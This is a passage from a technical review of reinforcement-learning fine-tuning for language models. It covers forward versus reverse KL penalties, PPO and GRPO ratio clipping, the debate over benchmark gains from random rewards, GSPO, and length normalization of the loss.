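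The forward KL may even restrain the policy where the reverse KL no longer does. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that choose between answering a question and abstaining. As the probability of one choice approaches 1, the gradient of the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, shrinks at the same rate as the reward gradient, so the penalty cannot restore a choice whose probability is near 0. The gradient of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$, does not shrink to 0. In the two-answer example, when the better answer has probability 0.9999, the gradient has magnitude 0.0009 for the reverse KL and 0.50 for the forward KL.

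Sampling removes much of this benefit. The policy gives the worse answer once in 10,000 samples. When it does, $w$ is 5,000 and that sample contributes a gradient of about 5,000, while the other 9,999 contribute almost nothing. The average gradient is correct for the forward KL, but a batch will usually produce either almost no gradient or a very large one. Stable training with k3 in the loss therefore depends on the policy staying where such ratios are rare.

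Other experiments with checked answers have given mixed results on which direction is better. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. They computed the penalty exactly on the 32 most likely tokens at each position and sampled the rest, which reduces noise and keeps the gradient unbiased in either direction. Across seven question sets, the forward KL averaged 42.3% and the reverse KL 36.4%. Adding a term that moves probability toward less likely tokens raised the reverse KL to 42.5%, so the forward KL probably did better because it kept the policy varied. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the reverse KL better on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the forward KL kept more variety than was useful there.

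Zhang and Ba also dispute the value of counting later tokens. In long reasoning traces, a correct sequence-level penalty penalizes an early token for the log-ratios of every token after it. When rewards are reliable, they found this unhelpful and recommend a token-level loss. Their evidence includes WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and a moving-average reference policy, which averaged 10.6% on the search tasks. GRPO with a token-level penalty and a moving-average reference averaged 34.8%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the penalty. The disagreement with Shah and colleagues, whose main runs capped responses at 1,024 tokens, may be related to response length, since a sum over more tokens is noisier.

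### Penalties in the reward under GRPO

Moving k1 into the reward is not a safe fix for every algorithm. Yao and colleagues tried it with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, and training collapsed on all of them. Their result differs from that of Shah and colleagues because GRPO then divides the reward by each group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group has four correct responses, each with a reward of 1, and KL penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Before the penalty, their rewards are equal, so none should have an advantage over the others. Subtracting the penalties makes the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Penalties ten times as large would give the same advantages. When every response in a group is right, or every response is wrong, the penalty alone determines the advantages, and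 any positive $\beta$ gives the same values.

Yao and colleagues avoid this by computing GRPO's advantage from the checker's reward alone, then subtracting $\beta \sum_{s \ge t} \delta_s$ from it at each token. This accounts for each token's effect on the penalty at later tokens without changing the group statistics. The table shows the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks.

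| Penalty | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| In the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| k1 in the reward, before the division | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| Future log-ratios, after the division | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

The correction helps most on the largest model but does worse than the ordinary loss on the middle-sized one, so a correct gradient is evidently not the only thing that affects performance at this scale.

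### Penalties on stale samples

The derivations above assume the samples come from the current policy. Large systems often generate responses with weights several updates old, in which case none of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 computed on tokens from any source other than the current policy is still a non-negative measure of difference, but no longer estimates either KL.

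Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B asynchronously on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a number by arithmetic, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training became unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward at $\beta = 0.005$. At the same $\beta$, training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH showed the same pattern at level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

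Runs that failed without a penalty thus succeeded with a biased one, provided that it pulled the policy toward the reference policy. Using k1 in the loss gets worse when the samples are stale. Its gradient, averaged over samples from the older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is $-\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_\theta)$, which is no longer zero after the policy has moved. Minimizing this loss therefore pushes the policy further from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

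A KL penalty can have this stabilizing effect even when the reference policy is not the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO and penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the batch. Training worked with $\beta = 0.04$, but errors increased over training when there was no penalty and the reward came only at the end of each attempt. This kind of penalty limits the size of each step but not how far the policy can move over a long run, so its purpose is closer to that of PPO's clipping than to that of the KL term in RLHF theory.

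*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model from the company that introduced GRPO, corrects the penalty in the loss. It multiplies k3 by the probability ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ at each token. Since the ratio also depends on the weights, the product rule now supplies the part that was missing:

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\, k_3) = \rho\,\big(k_3 + 1 - w\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \rho\, k_1\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

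The two copies of $w$ cancel on every sample, leaving the correct token-level gradient for the reverse KL, reweighted for the age of the token. In the example above with one worse answer in 10,000, that sample's gradient falls from about 5,000 to 8.5 when the samples are fresh. The report identifies these unbounded weights as a source of noisy updates and unstable training. The correction works even on the first update, when $\rho$ equals 1, because the gradient of $\rho$ is not zero, but it does not add the effect on later tokens. The report introduces the correction alongside three other stabilizing measures, so the model's final results do not show how much it contributed.

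### Training without the penalty

In RLHF the KL penalty guards against a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but a checker that compares the final answer with a known solution stays accurate however far the policy drifts. Long reasoning may also require a policy unlike the one training started from. *DAPO* dropped the penalty to allow more exploration, which also frees the memory a reference model would use.

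The evidence from checked answers partly supports this. Shah and colleagues got higher scores with lower values of $\beta$, and no penalty worked best when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of code. The 30-billion-parameter model in the table above also did better without a penalty than with the usual one in the loss. But the 4-billion-parameter model lost nine points without it, and Zhang and Ba needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Whether the penalty is needed seems to depend on how stable the rest of the setup is, including how old the samples are.

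Implementations therefore differ in whether and how they apply the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept the penalty but varied its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The same training stage also covered general tasks scored by a learned reward model, where the original argument for a penalty still applies. Among open training libraries, Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss, according to Shah and colleagues, while verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL have settings for k1 in the reward. The objective printed in a paper may differ from the one used in training. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools while reasoning, prints the full GRPO objective with the k3 penalty but lists a $\beta$ of 0.0 among its settings.

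## Clipping the probability ratio, and the gains from random rewards

A KL penalty toward the reference policy limits how far a policy drifts over a whole run. PPO's clipping is meant to stop the policy from changing too much on one batch of samples. Unlike the reward clipping discussed earlier, it doesn't change the reward, and it has no effect when steps are small enough, so it preserves the objective. When it does take effect, it can bias the gradient. That bias became the subject of a dispute in 2025, after researchers found that training on random rewards could raise a language model's score on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20 points.

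### The guarantee behind trust regions

PPO simplifies an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which rests on a guarantee about reusing samples. Leave out the KL penalty, and let $A_t$ be the exact advantage of the token at position $t$ under the old policy. The true gain from moving to a new policy $\pi$, and the estimate of that gain from old samples, are

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t A_t\Big], \qquad L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t A_t\Big]$$

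The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the new policy's choice of the token at position $t$, but the tokens before it still come from the old policy. The estimate is therefore wrong to the extent that the two policies begin their responses differently. TRPO's theorem bounds this error for discounted rewards. For responses of at most $T$ tokens, the same reasoning gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L(\pi) - T(T-1)\, A_{\max}\, \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

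where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}})$ for the next token at any point in any response. The right side is zero if the policy stays put, so an update that makes it positive must improve the policy. The trust region is the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the estimate can be relied on.

For long responses, this bound is too loose to use directly. With 1,000 tokens and advantages of up to 1, the factor in front of the KL is about a million, so an estimated gain of 0.01 is certain to be real only if $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is below about $10^{-8}$. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains that, in practice, TRPO sets a fixed limit on the KL and checks the average over sampled situations instead of the maximum. PPO drops the explicit limit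 and relies on clipping.

Clipping doesn't keep every ratio below 1.2. If it did, it would create a trust region too, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}})$ is the average of $\log \rho$ under the new policy and so could not exceed $\log 1.2 \approx 0.18$.

### What clipping removes from the gradient

Clipping affects a token's gradient only when the ratio is outside the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and the token's advantage would push the ratio further out.

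| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | Zero | No further push up, but no pull back |
| Positive | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Kept | Pushed up, toward the band |
| Negative | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | Kept | Pushed down, toward the band |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Zero | No further push down, but no pull back |

A ratio can leave the band in several ways. A single update can overshoot, because every ratio starts at 1 and the clip does not affect the first step. Tokens also share the network's weights, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. Optimizers such as Adam also use momentum, which can keep moving the weights after a token's gradient is zero.

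In the two-answer example of the overshoot, the policy starts at even odds, the baseline is 0.5, and a single sample gives a gradient of 0.25. With a learning rate of 4, one update raises $\theta$ from 0 to 1 and the probability of the better answer from 0.5 to 0.731. If the policy sampled the better answer, its ratio is then 1.46, above the limit of 1.2. Clipping sets the gradient to zero, so the probability stays at 0.731.

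Clipping has no effect when training makes a single, exactly on-policy update per batch. DeepSeek's first GRPO run did this, so the clip in its published objective was inactive. If the sampling and training software compute different probabilities, however, the update is not exactly on-policy, and the ratios can be wrong from the start.

### How much of PPO's success came from clipping

When Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, even though the average KL between successive policies stayed small. PPO's standard code also contained nine details that its paper barely described or left out, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, a special initialization and a falling learning rate. To separate the effects of these details from those of the algorithm, they trained PPO and TRPO with and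 without the details, using at least 80 agents for each estimate. They also trained a version of PPO without clipping.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

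Adding PPO's implementation details to TRPO closed about half of TRPO's gap to standard PPO on Walker2d and nine tenths on Hopper, and put TRPO ahead on Humanoid. Much of the improvement that people had credited to PPO's clipping therefore came from these details.

Removing the clip did little harm to performance on two of the three tasks. This seems to conflict with the original PPO paper, where the version without clipping or a penalty did worse than a random policy. Tuning may explain the difference. In their search, Engstrom and colleagues selected policy learning rates for the unclipped version that were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO, and smaller steps partly do what clipping is meant to do. The unclipped version also had more settings to search over. As with the original PPO tests, the size of these effects may not carry over to language models.

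### A benchmark gain from coin flips

Random rewards offer an unusually clean test of clipping. If a coin flip decides each reward, every policy has the same expected reward and is therefore optimal. The advantages are independent of the responses and average to zero, so the average unclipped gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[A\, \nabla_\theta \rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \rho] = 0$$

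Any systematic change in the policy must then come from the optimizer.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They used no KL penalty and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also raised accuracy. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards.

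The Qwen model's tendency to write Python code helps to explain the gain. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. In a separate test without training, Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, and accuracy rose to 64.4%.

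So the random rewards strengthened a habit the model already had. Researchers disagree about why they did so and whether the habit reflects reasoning or memory.

### How clipping could favour common tokens

Shao and colleagues propose that the clip itself supplies a direction. For a token above the band, the clip drops the updates with positive advantage and keeps those with negative advantage. For a token below the band, it does the reverse. Let $\mu$ be the chance of a positive advantage times its average size. Averaging over the coin flips gives

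$$\mathbb{E}_A[\text{gradient}] = \begin{cases} -\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ +\mu\, \nabla_\theta \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

This calculation requires a token's advantage to be independent of the current weights. The training setup meets that condition because it splits each batch of 1,024 responses into eight updates and uses each response only once. When a response is used, earlier updates have already changed its ratios, but its own coin-flip reward has not yet affected the weights.

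On average, the clipped gradient thus pulls tokens back toward the band from either side. It can favour common tokens only if common and rare tokens leave their bands differently. The table compares a token with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.01, at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A logit is the raw score a network gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The last two rows show how far a token's logit must change to reach each limit, with other logits fixed.

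| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Upper limit | 0.96 | 0.012 |
| Lower limit | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Logit change to reach the upper limit | +1.79 | +0.184 |
| Logit change to reach the lower limit | −0.81 | −0.225 |

Shao and colleagues base their argument on how far clipping lets a token's probability move. With a clip range of 0.2, a common token with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16 before clipping applies, while a rare token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. A token with a probability above 0.833 can never reach its upper limit, because that limit exceeds 1.

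This could cause a drift because small random updates seldom push the common token out of its band but can push out the rare one. The rare token needs a slightly smaller logit change to reach the top of its band than the bottom. Above the band, the updates that survive clipping push it back down, and most of the probability it loses goes to common tokens. Over many batches, the policy would concentrate on what it already tends to write. This reasoning treats upward and downward logit changes as equally likely, so it gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

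Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by turning clipping off in three ways. They removed it from the loss, used all 1,024 responses in one update, or sampled fewer responses so that one update used them all. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens and the share of answers with code both rose. Without it, token probabilities stayed roughly constant and random rewards produced no robust gain.

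These runs support the clipping explanation but do not prove it. The large-batch runs made one eighth as many updates, which alone could explain why little changed. When the clip was removed from the loss, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, therefore presented clipping as a hypothesis. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present it as the explanation.

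### Memorized problems and low baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gain to contamination, meaning the benchmark's problems had leaked into the model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none of the problems.

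They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The reconstruction figures are strong evidence that the model had memorized much of MATH-500. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gain, because it removes the leak but also changes the type of task, and a habit that helps with word problems may not help with long calculations.

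Data from Shao and colleagues are also consistent with the leak. Random rewards improved accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME questions, but the gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 questions, which were written after the model's training data ended.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling an answer. In its tests, however, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also count real improvement as leakage.

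Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard markup around a prompt, sharply lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models, which had not been trained on it. Much of the apparent improvement in their replication only restored the accuracy the model had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, compared their results with baselines that were too low. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that higher starting score, the same final accuracy would be a gain of 6.5 points.

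None of this rules out the clipping explanation. The model could have stored material from contaminated training data, and clipping could be how an uninformative reward brought it out.

### Evidence that the clip is too weak

Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the experiment several times and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. The clip was active on at most 0.2% of tokens. They also derived a bound showing that, for these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. They concluded that the correction is too small for the model to learn anything from it.

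The bound compares average absolute sizes, so it doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of the gains. Under random rewards the unclipped part is noise with an average of zero, so a correction one seventeenth as large could still dominate over many batches if it always pointed the same way. The repeated runs are better evidence against the clipping account, since they show that a model can improve without any clipping.

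Clipping did consistently change entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. Noise alone can cause this rise, even when the average gradient is zero. In the two-answer example, let $\theta = 3$, so that the better answer has probability 0.953 and the entropy is 0.191. A random step of 1 up or down leaves the average $\theta$ at 3, but the entropy becomes 0.090 or 0.365, with an average of 0.228. Chen and colleagues show that noise raises entropy when one of two choices has a probability above 0.824, and lowers it when the probabilities are more even.

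Accuracy improved both in runs where entropy rose and in runs where it fell, so they reject the idea that lower entropy causes the gains. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, where lower entropy brought no clear improvement.

Chen and colleagues found gains in other model families too. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. A clipped version also improved, and QwQ-32B gained early in training on AIME problems. These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models. They are less convincing as evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher were trained on MATH-500.

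The paper's explanation, which is based on the number of correct responses in a group, can explain why stronger models fluctuate less under random rewards, but not why they improve. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, random labels reduce the total advantage of the correct responses by an average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards should harm stronger models less. But a perfect checker would give the correct responses a total advantage of exactly $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, so random rewards leave them with an average of zero, whether the model is strong or weak.

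### Algorithms without the heuristics

If clipping or normalization causes the gains from random rewards, an algorithm that follows the true gradient should not change accuracy when rewards are random. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this on the MATH dataset with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared GRPO and PPO with RLOO, which uses the mean reward of the other responses as its baseline, and REBEL, which fits the policy by regression on reward differences. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and improved only with correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably but in no consistent direction. For example, GRPO improved with one seed and got worse with another.

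A second experiment, which did not involve language, had the policy choose between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever action had been more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. Memorized benchmark problems cannot explain this drift, so it is the clearest evidence that GRPO itself is biased toward actions the policy is already more likely to take. The experiment does not show that this bias is large enough to explain the 21-point gain on MATH-500.

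Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the heuristics and, according to Chen and colleagues, also to artifacts of evaluation. The flat RLOO runs of Oertell and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the unclipped GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues, which often improved. But unclipped GRPO, unlike RLOO, still divides by the group's standard deviation, and the setups may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

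Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two limits. With random rewards and small steps, in one of their two models of the update, the change in entropy is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(s_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(s_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token is below or above its band, $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the average values of $-\log \pi$ for such tokens, and $H$ is the entropy. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.8 and gives 20 other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is 1.10, while $-\log \pi$ is 4.61 for each rare token. If mostly rare tokens leave the band, both brackets are positive. The lower limit raises entropy by preventing rare tokens from losing more probability, and the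 upper limit reduces it by preventing them from gaining more. The signs depend on most of the probability being concentrated on a few tokens, which is typical of pretrained language models but not true of every policy.

Park and colleagues think falling entropy consistently drives the gains from random rewards across model families. The runs where accuracy and entropy rose together are evidence against this as a general rule.

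### The state of the dispute in autumn 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that challenges several of these accounts. They took two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data. They had each checkpoint generate responses to synthetic school mathematics problems, then trained both checkpoints on each set of responses, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

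| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more even when it learned from the same responses and coin-flip rewards, so the number of correct responses in a group can't fully explain the difference. Leaks of specific test problems can't either, because the problems were synthetic, though mid-training may have taught the model the general type of task.

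The table also shows that a single run can be misleading. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5. A run's performance can change even when the average gradient is zero, so random-reward experiments need many seeds to provide much evidence about bias.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. This suggests that the prompt brings out a way of answering that random updates can then strengthen.

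*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can improve performance on a narrow set of prompts if the model already gives the correct answers high probability. On a broad set, they raised entropy and damaged the model's abilities. This would explain why experiments with different data reached opposite conclusions, but it does not settle what role clipping plays.

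Researchers broadly agree that random rewards carry no information about correctness, that clipping can make the average gradient nonzero, and that any gain depends on what the model could already do. They disagree about whether clipping causes the benchmark gains, whether contamination is necessary, and whether entropy is a cause or a side effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, still treated the question as open. The two-action experiment is strong evidence of a bias in GRPO, but this bias is unlikely to be the only cause of the gains because models also improved without clipping.

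The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also gives less controversial practical advice, which is to test new methods on several model families and include a random-reward run as a control. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

All of these experiments use random numbers as rewards in place of the automatic checker used in verifiable-reward training, and the main ones have no KL penalty. In RLHF, the KL penalty would counteract a drift toward common tokens by pulling the policy toward the reference policy, so the drift probably has a smaller effect there. Clipping can also help when rewards are only partly random. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with randomly flipped rewards in which restoring the clip raised accuracy by about 6 points.

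### Raising the upper limit and clipping whole responses

*DAPO* addresses the loss of entropy by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 while keeping the lower limit at 0.8. A token's probability can then grow from 0.01 to 0.0128 before the clip stops it, rather than to 0.012, which is a 40% larger increase. For a token with probability 0.8, the new limit is above 1, so the clip never stops its probability from growing.

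The logit calculation suggests why such a small change might matter. The rare token now reaches its upper limit after a logit increase of 0.250 and its lower limit after a decrease of 0.225. It therefore reaches the lower limit first, which reverses the drift in the simple argument above. The reversal happens at an upper limit close to 1.25, because a rise by a factor of 1.25 exactly undoes a fall to 0.8.

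This is the wider clipping range that added two points in *DAPO*'s sequence of changes. Park and colleagues show that moving the lower limit closer to 1 also raises entropy, because it clips more negative updates. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, adjusting the limits prevented entropy collapse and kept the model's solutions more varied over repeated attempts. Both adjustments still leave the gradient biased, because they replace one clipping bias with another that preserves more exploration.

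Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), introduced by Alibaba's Qwen team in 2025, addresses a mismatch between the reward and the ratio. The reward belongs to a whole response, but PPO and GRPO compute a separate ratio for each token, and those ratios are noisy. The exact correction for a whole response would be the product of its token ratios, which soon becomes unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. GSPO takes the root of the product:

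$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \rho_{i,t}\right)$$

In this example $s_i$ is 1.01. Because $s_i$ averages over the response, random variation in single tokens largely cancels. One token with a ratio of 3 among 999 unchanged ones gives an $s_i$ of only 1.0011, so GSPO needs a much narrower band than token-level clipping. When a response's $s_i$ crosses the limit in the direction of its advantage, all of its tokens drop out of the gradient.

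Taking the root keeps the ratio stable, but the ratio no longer exactly corrects for sampling from an older policy. GSPO reduces noise but adds some bias. Its clip still removes gradients without pulling the policy back.

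## Dividing the loss by response length

Taking the root in GSPO also divides each token's gradient by the length of its response. GRPO and most PPO code do the same when they average a response's loss over its tokens. In training on verifiable rewards, this can make wrong answers longer, which matters because researchers have treated increasing length as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

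### A mean where the policy gradient has a sum

Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, uses essentially the same final step for PPO and GRPO:

```python
loss = ((per_token_loss * mask).sum(dim=1) / mask.sum(dim=1)).mean()
```

The mask is 1 for tokens in the response and 0 for the prompt and padding. The code adds up each response's token losses, divides by the number of tokens and then averages over responses. The lecture's code for the plain policy gradient has no such division. It sums the token log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the advantage, as the theory requires:

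$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token has weight $A$ in this sum, however long the response is. With the masked mean, the weight becomes $A/|y|$.

Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training pushes down the long answer's tokens a tenth as hard. If both answers are right and have an advantage of 1, the weights are 0.01 and 0.001, so training favours the short one.

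Summing the loss over tokens already treats the response as a unit, since $A$ multiplies the log-probability of the whole response once. Lambert notes that averaging within each response seems natural because we care about outcomes, not individual tokens, but the sum is consistent with that reason too.

### When the length bias takes effect

Dividing the loss by response length $|y|$ has the same effect as replacing the advantage $r - b$ with $(r - b)/|y|$, where $b$ is the baseline. If rewards are 0 or 1, $b$ is the average accuracy on the prompt, and $p_L$ is the accuracy of responses with $L$ tokens, then the average weight on responses of that length is $(p_L - b)/L$.

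If accuracy is the same at every length, this average is zero, because the push toward short right answers cancels the push toward long wrong ones. The bias therefore affects length only when accuracy varies with length. In the next example, three lengths are equally common and the average accuracy is 50%.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Average weight with a sum | Average weight with a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
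| 500 | 80% | +0.3 | +0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 40% | −0.1 | −0.0001 |
| 4,000 | 30% | −0.2 | −0.00005 |

If the loss is a sum over tokens, training discourages the 4,000-token responses most, because they are the least accurate. Taking the mean over each response's tokens instead makes training discourage them only half as much as the 1,000-token responses.

In the ideal case, dividing the loss by response length does not change the best policy for the RLHF objective. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, every response to a prompt has the same net reward under the closed-form optimal policy. If the baseline equals that reward, every advantage is zero, so dividing by length has no effect.

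An inaccurate baseline does change the result. Suppose the baseline is too high by $\delta$, and let $\bar{L}$ be the policy's average response length. For a policy that can represent any distribution, the gradient is zero only if the net reward minus the baseline, divided by $|y|$, is the same for every response. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \delta\, |y| / \bar{L}}{\beta}\right)$$

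The baseline error acts as a bonus for every token. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of a response of twice the average length, relative to one of average length, is 7.4 times what it should be. A single baseline for the whole batch is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones, so it would reward length on hard prompts and penalize it on easy ones. If the loss is summed over tokens instead of divided by length, a constant error in the baseline cancels.

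Even with an accurate baseline, a finite run stops short of the optimum, and the unequal weights affect which policy it reaches.

### A possible habit from pretraining

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked the PPO loss in five open codebases: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided by response length, although they write the PPO objective as a sum over tokens. The original PPO paper averages over all the tokens in a batch, which also gives every token equal weight. The mismatch between code and objective predates GRPO.

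Liu and colleagues suspect that the division began as a habit from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into contexts of a fixed length, so taking the mean divides every loss by the same constant and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so taking the mean changes their relative weights.

Their version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO for "done right", fixes this by replacing the response length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. The choice of constant affects only the size of the gradient. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

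### What happened when both divisions were removed

Liu and colleagues tested the fix by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Training used an automatic checker and no KL penalty. They evaluated the models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

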